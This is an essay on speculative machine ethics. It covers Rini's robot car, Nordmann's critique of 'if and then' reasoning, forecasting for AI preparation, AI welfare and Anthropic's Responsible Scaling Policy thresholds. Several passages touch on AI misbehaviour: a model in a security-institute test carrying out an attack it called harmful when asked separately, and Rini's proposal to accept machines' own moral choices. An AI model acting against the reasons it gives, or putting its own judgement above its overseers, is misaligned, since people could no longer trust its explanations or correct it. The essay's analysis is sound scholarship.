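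In the late 1990s Henry Thompson, of the University of Edinburgh, imagined a mechanical magistrate that would know every statute and precedent, have no friends or enemies in court, and never be tired. He thought people would still hesitate to let it judge them, because they expect a judge to take responsibility for a verdict, not just produce it. Children learn to take responsibility by living among people who do, and adults give them the chance because they remember being children themselves. Nobody has that reason to trust a machine, so it would need to prove itself before getting the upbringing that might make it trustworthy. Thompson concluded that we want compassion and shared values in a judge more than detachment, an argument that doesn't depend on when such a machine might be built.

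Wallach and Allen preferred to move away from speculation. The last chapter of *Moral Machines* begins with invented headlines, including "Robots March on Washington Demanding Their Civil Rights". Wallach read them aloud in 2008 at a colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons". He then said that there were very few articles about building moral decision-making into machines compared with the amount written about speculative futures. He and Allen discussed robots' rights, and even human-robot marriage, but considered these questions futuristic compared with their book's aims. They were mainly interested in machines whose decisions already affected people. In a later editorial, Wallach wrote that for the foreseeable future the field would mostly be about making autonomous systems safe and getting them to reflect human values.

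Some of their examples were hypothetical but concerned products that engineers were already developing. Peter Norvig of Google had suggested imagining that robots drive half the cars on American highways and that deaths fall from about 42,000 a year to 31,000. Would the manufacturers be rewarded for the 11,000 lives saved, or would they face ten thousand lawsuits over deaths blamed on the robot drivers?

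*The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019) covers the next three decades but gives no date for superintelligence. It acknowledges that people dispute whether superintelligence is feasible, then considers what people and superintelligent machines would owe each other.

### Rini's robot car

The philosopher Regina Rini did choose a year for her example in *Raising good robots* (2017). She asks readers to imagine that it is 2026 and that a driverless car is taking their two children to school with no adult on board. Three other children appear in the road, which is too slippery for the car to stop. The car can run them over or swerve into a flooded ditch, where the readers' own children will almost certainly drown.

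The example is part of her case against what she calls the Celestial view, that moral truths hold for every rational being, human or not. On one version of this view, only the number of deaths matters and your attachment to your own children is an accident of evolution, so a car without that attachment ought to swerve. Rini objects that we could never tell whether such a machine was right. Experts baffled by a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016 could judge it by the result, because the program won, but moral decisions have no win or loss to judge them by. A machine that had become morally better than us might look like one that had gone badly wrong, and we would probably switch off both.

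The alternative is the Organic view, that morality grows out of the nature of a particular kind of being. Engineers could then train machines to share human morality. But a machine able to reflect might one day ask why it had values suited to somebody else's nature, and the honest answer would be that this was convenient for us. Rini thinks the machine would feel as oppressed groups have felt on discovering that the morality they learned served the powerful. She recommends treating intelligent machines like adolescent children. She thinks we should argue with them, accept moral choices that seem strange to us if they can give reasons we understand, and stop them only when there is a risk of obvious, immediate harm.

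In 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so people can compare Rini's imaginary car with real ones. The question of whether two children should die to save three is still the same. But Rini's example takes it as certain that there are three children ahead and that two will drown in the ditch, while a real car has only uncertain estimates of what is in front of it, whether it can stop, and how deep the water is. Deciding what a real car should do therefore also means deciding how certain these estimates must be before it swerves.

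The more important change is that chatbots now explain their moral choices fluently, and readers often prefer their reasons to a human's. In 2017 it seemed that a machine might be unable to explain such choices. Machines can now meet Rini's condition easily, perhaps too easily. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a model carried out an attack that it would often call harmful when asked separately. Parents have had years to learn whether a teenager's stated reasons match what the teenager does. To serve Rini's purpose, the condition would have to include evidence that the machine acts on the reasons it gives.

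She also says that we shouldn't tinker with such machines' minds to change their morals. Her advice is about independent rational agents that reflect on their own nature, and it applies whenever such machines exist. Developers retrain their models all the time, but it is disputed whether any existing model is an agent of this kind.

### Three arguments for going ahead

These writers rely on three arguments, which they don't usually spell out. The first is about conditional claims:

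1. Some moral claims have the form "if a machine had these features, we ought to treat it in this way".
2. Whether such a claim is true depends on what the features imply, not on whether or when a machine will have them.
3. So we can find out whether such claims are true without making any predictions.

This seems right. A contract can state what happens if the builder goes bankrupt without predicting that he will, and LaChat's objection to experimenting on an artificial person works in the same way. But the conclusion is still conditional. "If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to torment it" gives no one a reason to act until they have reason to think that some machine can suffer, or soon will. There are also endlessly many true conditionals. Rini imagines robots that care about sofas as much as we care about babies, and one could work out a whole ethics for living with them. Somebody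 has to choose which suppositions to work on, and it is hard to choose sensibly without considering which might come true.

Wallach and Allen's argument starts from existing machines:

1. Machines already make decisions that help or harm people, in situations that their designers didn't foresee.
2. Where machines do this, somebody ought to consider how they should decide.
3. So somebody ought to consider it now, whatever happens with general AI.

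This is the only one of the three arguments we can use to decide what to do today without a forecast. Its first premise was true when a card company's computer blocked Allen's fuel purchase, and it is much more obviously true of AI agents that work at a computer for hours unsupervised. But the conclusion covers only machines that exist. A wrongly blocked credit card is a good reason to ask how payment systems should treat customers, but no reason to discuss whether robots may marry. The right answer may also be that a particular machine should pass the case to a person rather than decide.

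The argument from imagined machines is about us:

1. By imagining a machine in a human role, we can take away one feature of the person who normally fills it and keep the rest.
2. If our verdict changes, that feature matters to us.
3. It is worth knowing what matters to us, even if nobody ever builds the machine.

It is hard to take away only one feature. Thompson's magistrate lacks a sense of responsibility, but it also lacks a body, a childhood and a face, and it is unfamiliar. People might reject it simply because they distrust machines. One could check this by imagining two more judges. One is a human whose verdicts nobody can criticise or appeal against, and who will never lose her job. The other is a machine whose verdicts take effect only when a named official has signed them and agreed to answer for them. Someone who rejects the human and accepts the machine does care about responsibility,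 as Thompson thought, but doesn't need the machine itself to have it.

Imagined machines can be useful if they are discussed with that sort of care. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* suggests that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise overlook and let them raise questions that nobody otherwise would. The grenade example does this quite well.

The related claim that we learn about morality by trying to build moral machines is more controversial. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reply that programming an ethical theory into a machine reveals little about human morality, because people don't reason by ethical theories. Emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation influence their judgements. This is a fair point about how people think, but we can also learn what they ought to think.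 Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, mention MedEthEx, the program trained on an ethicist's verdicts, whose makers say it revealed a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Alan Winfield says his experiments with a simple robot facing a balanced dilemma taught him that robots don't resolve dilemmas better than people do. Both lessons came from existing machines, so they support research on prototypes, not speculation about machines that are far out of reach.

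### How "if" turns into "since"

The best-known attack on this kind of writing comes from the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann, who was mainly concerned with nanotechnology and human enhancement. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes sentences that begin with a possible technology and end with a consequence that needs attention now, so that what was merely possible comes to seem inevitable.

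One of his examples is the claim that if machines come to act more and more on their own, we must rewrite the criminal law so that courts can hold the machines themselves responsible. The first half is a supposition, but the second sounds as if parliament should act this year. A more careful version would be "if machines ever act so independently that it no longer makes sense to hold their makers or owners responsible, we will need to change the criminal law". This leaves open whether that will happen and gives lawyers a condition to watch for.

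Nordmann's most dramatic example is about ageing. One could reasonably say that if we could ever make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the version he attacks, anyone who doubts that research can achieve this soon is already complicit in murder. The philosopher Rebecca Roache pointed out that he doesn't attribute this argument to anybody. His example therefore illustrates how bad such reasoning can get, but it isn't evidence that anyone reasoned this way.

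Rini's essay is a milder case. Near the beginning she writes "if and when AI appears", but by the end she says intelligent machines "will be our intellectual children". In between, she mostly discusses what such machines would be like, which is no reason to expect them. Keeping the "if" would not weaken her conclusions about how to treat them.

The slide matters to Nordmann partly because he considers ethical concern a scarce resource. Ethicists who spend time on remote technologies have less for present ones, and by debating a promised technology they make the promise more believable. With global warming, he says, people made sure the trend was real before looking for ways to stop it. He wants ethicists to ask why we should now accept a particular promise about the future, rather than what the future will bring.

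But Nordmann's criticism includes a forecast of its own, because he called a future with human-level AI "incredible" without giving a probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without such AI relied on a big assumption that could well be false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating the two outcomes as equally likely just because nobody could be certain, but the passage he quotes doesn't go that far. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the date by which human-level AI had even odds of arriving fell before 2050. Bostrom's possibility was therefore worth considering, although his reason, that nobody had ruled it out, was weak. Nordmann was right that writers should keep presenting human-level AI as hypothetical, but that doesn't make it far-fetched.

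Roache replied to him in 2008 that if ethicists avoided everything speculative, science would advance without ethical guidance and they would have to give up some of their most important projects. She thought the important question was whether people concentrate on what is most valuable, not whether they speculate, and that an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

This is a good answer to Nordmann, but it doesn't help people who want to avoid forecasts. Suppose one outcome would be a thousand times more harmful than another. If it is a hundred times less likely, its expected harm is ten times as great, and it should probably get more attention. If it is ten thousand times less likely, its expected harm is a tenth as great. Someone who refuses to say anything about likelihood can't tell which case they are in, even before considering the resources that early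 preparation would take.

Grunwald, another participant in the nanotechnology debate, takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technologies, provided that writers make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on, but he considers it a kind of exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. That description fits what Thompson was doing well.

### When the details decide the answer

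Even a writer who discusses only what would follow if a moral machine were built has to leave most of the machine undescribed, and the missing details may decide the moral question. Thompson pictured one machine in one court. A real mechanical magistrate would probably be a program that ran in every court at once, so an odd prejudice in it would affect everybody, not just the people who came before one judge. The prejudice would also be easier to find than a human judge's, since researchers could test the program on thousands of invented cases, and the court could correct it everywhere in an afternoon. Whether defendants could appeal to a person and who could alter the program would also matter, and compassion might turn out to be a fairly small part of the problem.

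LaChat likewise imagined an individual that might have to grow up as a child does. Working through the United Nations' declaration of human rights, he asked whether such a being would have a right to move about, to found a family or to mature slowly. He admitted that all this was "somewhat silly", since engineers would probably build such AIs up in layers. If they could also copy one, pause it for a year and restore it from last week's backup, it would be unclear what would count as killing it, or how many votes a thousand copies should have. He also compared building a robot for a single purpose with engineering a baby without arms to make it a great soccer player. Doing that to a baby is horrifying because the child would want to do other things with its life, but whether the robot would want anything else is one of the missing details.

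Early writers on robots often assumed that engineers would build in a list of rules, so they discussed which rules to choose and how to rank them. The language models that now answer moral questions learned mostly from text. Companies also train them on written principles, so the old discussions were not wasted, but the writers could hardly have known how much the contents of the training text would matter.

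This objection affects some conclusions more than others. "It is wrong to make a machine suffer for no reason" holds for any machine that can suffer, however it works. Claims about who should be liable for a machine, or how a court should supervise it, depend much more on its design.

### Are moral machines inevitable?

Some writers give no date for moral machines but treat their arrival as a given rather than a possibility. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote Allen and Wallach's description of artificial moral agents as "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable", and argue that such agents are neither.

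They accept that robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. But they distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly is in such a situation, and its trainers make sure that it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The argument then takes the form of a dilemma:

1. A machine in a morally charged situation either has a moral role or it doesn't.
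2. If it has one, this was not inevitable, because people could have kept the role for themselves.
3. If it doesn't, it needs no moral reasoning, any more than a hospital's coffee machine does.
4. So moral machines are not inevitable.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins illustrate the second premise with Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator makes the decisions. They want machine ethicists to give better reasons for building moral machines, and meanwhile propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

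*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from several machine ethicists, who disagreed with each other. Fabio Fossa argued that Corti is the wrong example because it only assists a person. If a city automated its whole emergency service, he argued, the machine would take over the operators' moral decisions, even if its designers ignored this. Susan and Michael Anderson, who built MedEthEx, said they had foreseen machines whose independent actions matter ethically, and hence a need for machine ethics. They were happy to keep humans in charge where people disagree about what is right. Erica Neely came closest to defending inevitability in the ordinary sense. She wrote that humans tend to build things first and ask later whether they should have, and that it is implausible that they will suddenly stop partway along the path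 from toasters to general AI.

Winfield agreed with the critics that machines able to reason explicitly about ethics were not inevitable. He wrote that a moratorium on selling them seemed premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. Within a few years, companies were selling chatbots that apply moral principles to new cases. If these count, commercial development was much closer than he thought. But this doesn't show that it was inevitable, because companies chose to build and sell the chatbots and governments chose to allow it.

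Formosa and Ryan point out that even if moral machines were inevitable, that would not be a reason in favour of them. At most it would be a reason not to waste effort opposing them. They think some machines need moral judgement and others, such as toasters, don't. A machine may need it when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with something else, such as a patient's wish to refuse medicine. Even then, it needs moral judgement only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Their main example is a driverless car about to crash.

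Robbins has since suggested another solution, which is to restrict the machine's surroundings. A dishwasher works inside a box, so it can't hit anyone while washing plates. Driverless cars could have their own zones, with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that cars would still break down in front of each other and animals would still get in. Everyone outside the zones would also have to rely on human drivers, who may be more dangerous.

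Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "inevitable". Neely predicts that people will build moral machines, but she gives no date, so nobody can ever show that the prediction is false. Fossa claims that if people completely automate certain tasks, the machines will have to handle the moral side of those tasks. This conditional claim needs no date, and it leaves people free not to automate the tasks, which is the choice that van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to protect. They are right to reject inevitability in Neely's sense, at least as an established fact, but their dilemma doesn't refute Fossa.

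But denying a machine a moral role doesn't remove the moral decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves describe a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking, and a woman who has had a few drinks and needs the car to escape from a violent partner. The car makes no moral judgement, but its designers made one for her in advance, without knowing that she would be in danger.

### Rules for an honest "if"

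A few rules would prevent most of these mistakes:

1. **Describe the machine.** A writer should state what it can do and, where the conclusion depends on it, how it works, who controls it and whether anyone can copy it.
2. **Say whether it exists.** Readers should be able to tell whether an example is in use, in development or imaginary. Norvig's cars have moved from one group towards another since he described them.
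3. **Keep the "if" in the conclusion.** Anyone who wants to say what people should do today about a future machine has to add a premise about how likely it is, and defend that premise like any other forecast.
4. **Change the details.** If a conclusion about an artificial person fails once its makers can copy it, the conclusion was only about artificial persons that nobody can copy.
5. **Put a human in the machine's place.** If a human judge who never answers for her verdicts is just as objectionable as a mechanical one, the objection is not to machines.
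6. **Replace "inevitable" with a decision.** The writer should name the people who would have to choose to build or use the machine, and what might lead them to choose differently.
7. **Look again when a real machine arrives.** It will probably differ from the imagined one in ways that matter, as today's chatbots do from the machines in Rini's essay, which she feared might be unable to explain themselves.

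## Which ethical conclusions depend on a date

If courts that use a machine judge ought to let defendants appeal to a person, this is true whether the first such judge arrives in 2030 or 2130. But whether a government should start training people this year to hear those appeals depends a great deal on the date.

| Conclusion | Does it need a date? |
|---|---|
| Courts that use a machine judge should allow appeals to a person. | No. It applies whenever a court uses one. |
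| Doctors shouldn't recommend a chatbot for moral advice until someone has tested whether rewording a question changes its answer. | No. The chatbots already exist. |
| A foundation should move money from malaria to research on the rights of machines. | Yes. Malaria kills people now, and the research is urgent only if such machines are coming soon. |
| Parliament should pass a law this year on robots that act without any human control. | Yes. A law passed decades too early may describe the wrong machine, and one passed too late leaves injured people without a remedy. |

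Some things are worth doing whatever one thinks about when the machine will arrive. A hospital that records what its software recommended can use the records to find this year's mistakes, and will be better prepared if the software later takes on more. But most decisions about priorities, funding and law involve trade-offs, and people need at least rough probabilities for the arrival date to make them well.

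### Three people and a ten-year task

Suppose a country needs ten years to train inspectors and write rules for a powerful kind of machine, and the machine will do great harm if it arrives before this work is done. Nadia, Tom and Ruth disagree about when it will arrive, and they have to choose between starting to prepare now and starting in ten years.

| | Arrives within 10 years (too soon even if work starts now) | Arrives within 20 years (too soon if work starts in ten years) | Benefit of starting now |
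|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Tom | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Ruth | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

Starting now makes a difference only if the machine arrives between ten and twenty years from now. Nadia and Tom both put the chance of that at 20%, so they should make the same choice, even though her estimate of the chance that it arrives within ten years is three times his.

Suppose being prepared would avoid $100 billion of harm. Starting now is then worth $20 billion on average to Nadia and Tom, and $3 billion to Ruth. If starting early costs an extra $1 billion, all three should start now. At $10 billion, Ruth should wait, and at $30 billion, all three should wait. In general, all three should start now if the extra cost is below 3% of the harm avoided, and only Nadia and Tom should if it is between 3% and 20%.

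People who disagree about dates can therefore agree about what to do, but only within limits. Ruth's agreement depends on the price, and she and Nadia agree partly because the only question is when to start. Nadia thinks the country will probably be unprepared even if it starts today, so she may care more about slowing the machine down. A long enough delay could be worth up to 60 points to her, but at most 2 to Ruth. AI companies also face the question of whether to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up.

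Expecting the machine very soon can even weaken the case for a long preparation. Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 95% within ten years and 97% within twenty gains only 2 percentage points by starting now, less than Ruth gains. That person should look for a quicker preparation, even a cruder one.

Ruth would do better to wait one year and look again than to wait ten. If her 3 points are spread evenly over the second decade, she loses about 0.3 points for each year she waits for better evidence, while Tom loses about 2.

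### Russell's aliens

The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, for example, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe, since people were already putting huge resources into more capable AI.

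Russell also makes a comparison with aliens in *Human Compatible* (2019), which Henshall retells in *Stuart Russell*. A superior civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Russell had published an earlier version in 2014, with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. In that version, humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here and promises to leave the lights on.

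The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks a problem several decades away can't matter yet. But it contains a forecast, since the aliens are definitely coming and say roughly when. If they had written only that they might come some day, a modest response would be reasonable.

Another objection is that people will have chances to shape AI that they wouldn't have with an alien civilisation, as the blog post *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* points out. People can also decide not to build a particular machine, but have no say in whether aliens exist. These differences are real, but they don't favour waiting. If early choices shape the machine and later ones are harder to make, there is more reason to start early than there would be with aliens. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Barnett objects to such comparisons more generally, and his examples include aliens and octopuses.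 People do tend to treat these analogies as evidence about AI, when at most they illustrate a point that needs its own support.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more serious objection in *Russell's Human Compatible*, his 2020 review of the book. He thought the warning was too vague to act on. He compared it to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when nobody could have done much useful about them, rather than a warning about an asteroid. In such cases, he wrote, the best plan is usually to save general resources and wait until one knows more.

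Whether early preparation will suit the machine that arrives can matter more than the dates do. If preparation designed today has only a one in ten chance of suiting it, Nadia and Tom gain 2 points by starting now and Ruth gains 0.3, so an early start that costs the equivalent of 5% of the harm is a bad idea for all three. Hanson's objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because engineers can now study systems that already do much of what people were worried about. It still has some force for anyone who expects a very different method to produce general AI.

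Hanson also noticed that Russell was asking for two things, one much larger than the other. Russell quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem, without panic or a ban on AI research. But Russell also wanted the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build machines that learn what people prefer. Paying a few researchers would probably be cheap enough for Ruth, but changing what the whole field builds might not be.

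Russell's timeline in the book was about eighty years, which he described as more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. In 2023 he told Henshall that general AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. His advice to start early didn't change, but it had become much more urgent.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting to learn more also has a drawback, which Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people and companies depend on it, and in his words "control has become costly and slow".

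If he is right, there may be no good date for making a law. Collingridge argued against relying on better forecasting and wanted people to choose technologies that are easy to correct if they prove to be a mistake. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe some of his advice, which was to keep several options open, prefer many small units to a few large ones, and avoid large fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown. The technologies he criticised, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, took a long time to build and needed a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure.

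Much of this advice doesn't depend on a date. A hospital doesn't need to know how good machine counsellors will be in 2035 if it tries one on a single ward, keeps its human ethics staff and can cancel the contract within a month. If it dismisses those staff and signs a fifteen-year contract, it is relying on a forecast, even if nobody there has made one.

Collingridge also described what he called the hedging circle, in which a forecast becomes self-fulfilling. Energy planners expected demand to grow, so they built more power stations. Consumers responded to the extra supply by using more, and the original forecast looked correct. Something similar could happen with AI if predictions that it will arrive soon attract the money that makes it arrive soon, which is close to Nordmann's worry about debating promised technologies. The date would then depend partly on what people decide, so it would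 be a mistake to treat it as a fact about nature.

The main objection to the dilemma is that people have controlled many technologies fairly well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, divides the successes into three groups. In the first, the technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar. For example, a new kind of factory may still produce smoke, which regulators already understand. In the second, which includes aviation, accidents are hard to predict, but a few competent organisations run the system and can build in several layers of protection. The third group is risky scientific research. In the 1970s biologists paused their first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under stricter rules.

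These cases show that control can come in time, although regulators often started late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, and the article counts such late control as a success only where the damage builds up slowly and nature can recover. It also lists AI among the technologies that are hard to control because one name covers many different things. A law about software that advises families on ending treatment would have a clearer scope than a law about "AI", which could easily cover the wrong systems. Legislators could write the narrower law now, since such software already exists.

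Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify them in advance. This is a particular problem if the machines might be among those affected.

### The welfare of AI systems

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, as those of a baby or a dog do. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that AI systems of this kind could realistically exist before long. One version of the argument runs as follows:

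1. Consciousness is enough to make something a moral patient.
2. Certain features of a computer system are enough for consciousness. One candidate is a global workspace, in which many specialised processes share information. Another is an attention schema, which is a model the system has of its own attention.
3. Some AI systems will have these features in the near future.
4. So some AI systems will be moral patients in the near future.

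Long and colleagues claim only that there is a non-negligible chance that the premises are true. They think this is enough to give AI companies a responsibility to start taking reasonable, proportionate precautions now. They make a parallel argument from robust agency, roughly the ability to plan and pursue goals in a sophisticated way, in case such agency is enough for moral patienthood.

Only the third premise is about dates, but the call to act now depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first premise a 90% chance, gives the second a 20% chance if the first is true, and thinks the features have a 50% chance of appearing within ten years. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9%. If the features have only a 5% chance of appearing in that time, the result is 0.9%. Someone who thinks companies should take precautions against any risk above 1% would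 want them to act in the first case but not in the second.

Waiting to see what happens is a worse plan for AI consciousness than for most risks, because a company could build a conscious system without anyone being able to tell. People will eventually find out whether AI systems have a global workspace, but they may never find out whether having one is enough for consciousness. If somebody showed that a system already in use had the relevant features, the argument would no longer need a forecast, and all the remaining doubt would be about philosophy and the science of consciousness.

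### Rules triggered by abilities

A rule can require a machine's maker to take certain precautions once the machine has a certain ability, rather than from a set date. Nadia and Ruth could both accept such a rule, because Nadia expects it to apply soon and Ruth expects it to place almost no burden on makers for decades.

Anthropic has had a voluntary framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. One threshold in an earlier version was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that could do this needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also planned to use evidence that a model had reached a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act.

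An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without the stronger safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The distance needed depends on how fast abilities are growing and how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose that new security takes a year to install, and that the relevant ability, on some scale, doubles every four months. It will double three times in that year, so work has to start when the ability is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every two months, it will double six times, and work has to start at one sixty-fourth. A company that plans for the slower pace and gets the faster one will finish installing the security six months after the ability reaches the dangerous level.

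People also have to be able to measure the ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Both problems affect Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the speed of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

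Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met the threshold was based on an expectation. In a document dated the day before, the company said it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the document is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

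It makes sense to count expectations because faster progress shows up in benchmark results only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Observation doesn't always give a clear answer either. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold in July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, so crossing a threshold like this doesn't necessarily mean immediate danger.

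So ability-triggered rules still need forecasts to work in time, but the forecasts are easier to make. Predicting whether research will speed up over the next year is hard, but people have a much better record with short-term questions about specific measures than with the date of general AI. Ruth and Nadia might well agree on a one-year forecast even though they still disagree about the next twenty years.

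Outsiders can't judge Anthropic's forecast, though. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR also could not publish some material, including forecasts about future models, because Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The public part of the claim is closer to a prophecy than a forecast because, although the policy defines the event, the claim has no public date or probability.

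It is also unclear how much follows from meeting the threshold. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company. It makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In November it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. The company writes the policy, judges whether it has met the threshold and can revise the policy, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Collingridge would have liked how easy the policy is to correct, but it doesn't bind Anthropic very much because the company can rewrite it in a few weeks.

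Anthropic could make its judgement easier to check without publishing the research behind it. It could state how likely it thinks a given acceleration is by a given date, and ask an outside evaluator with access to the data to report what happened.
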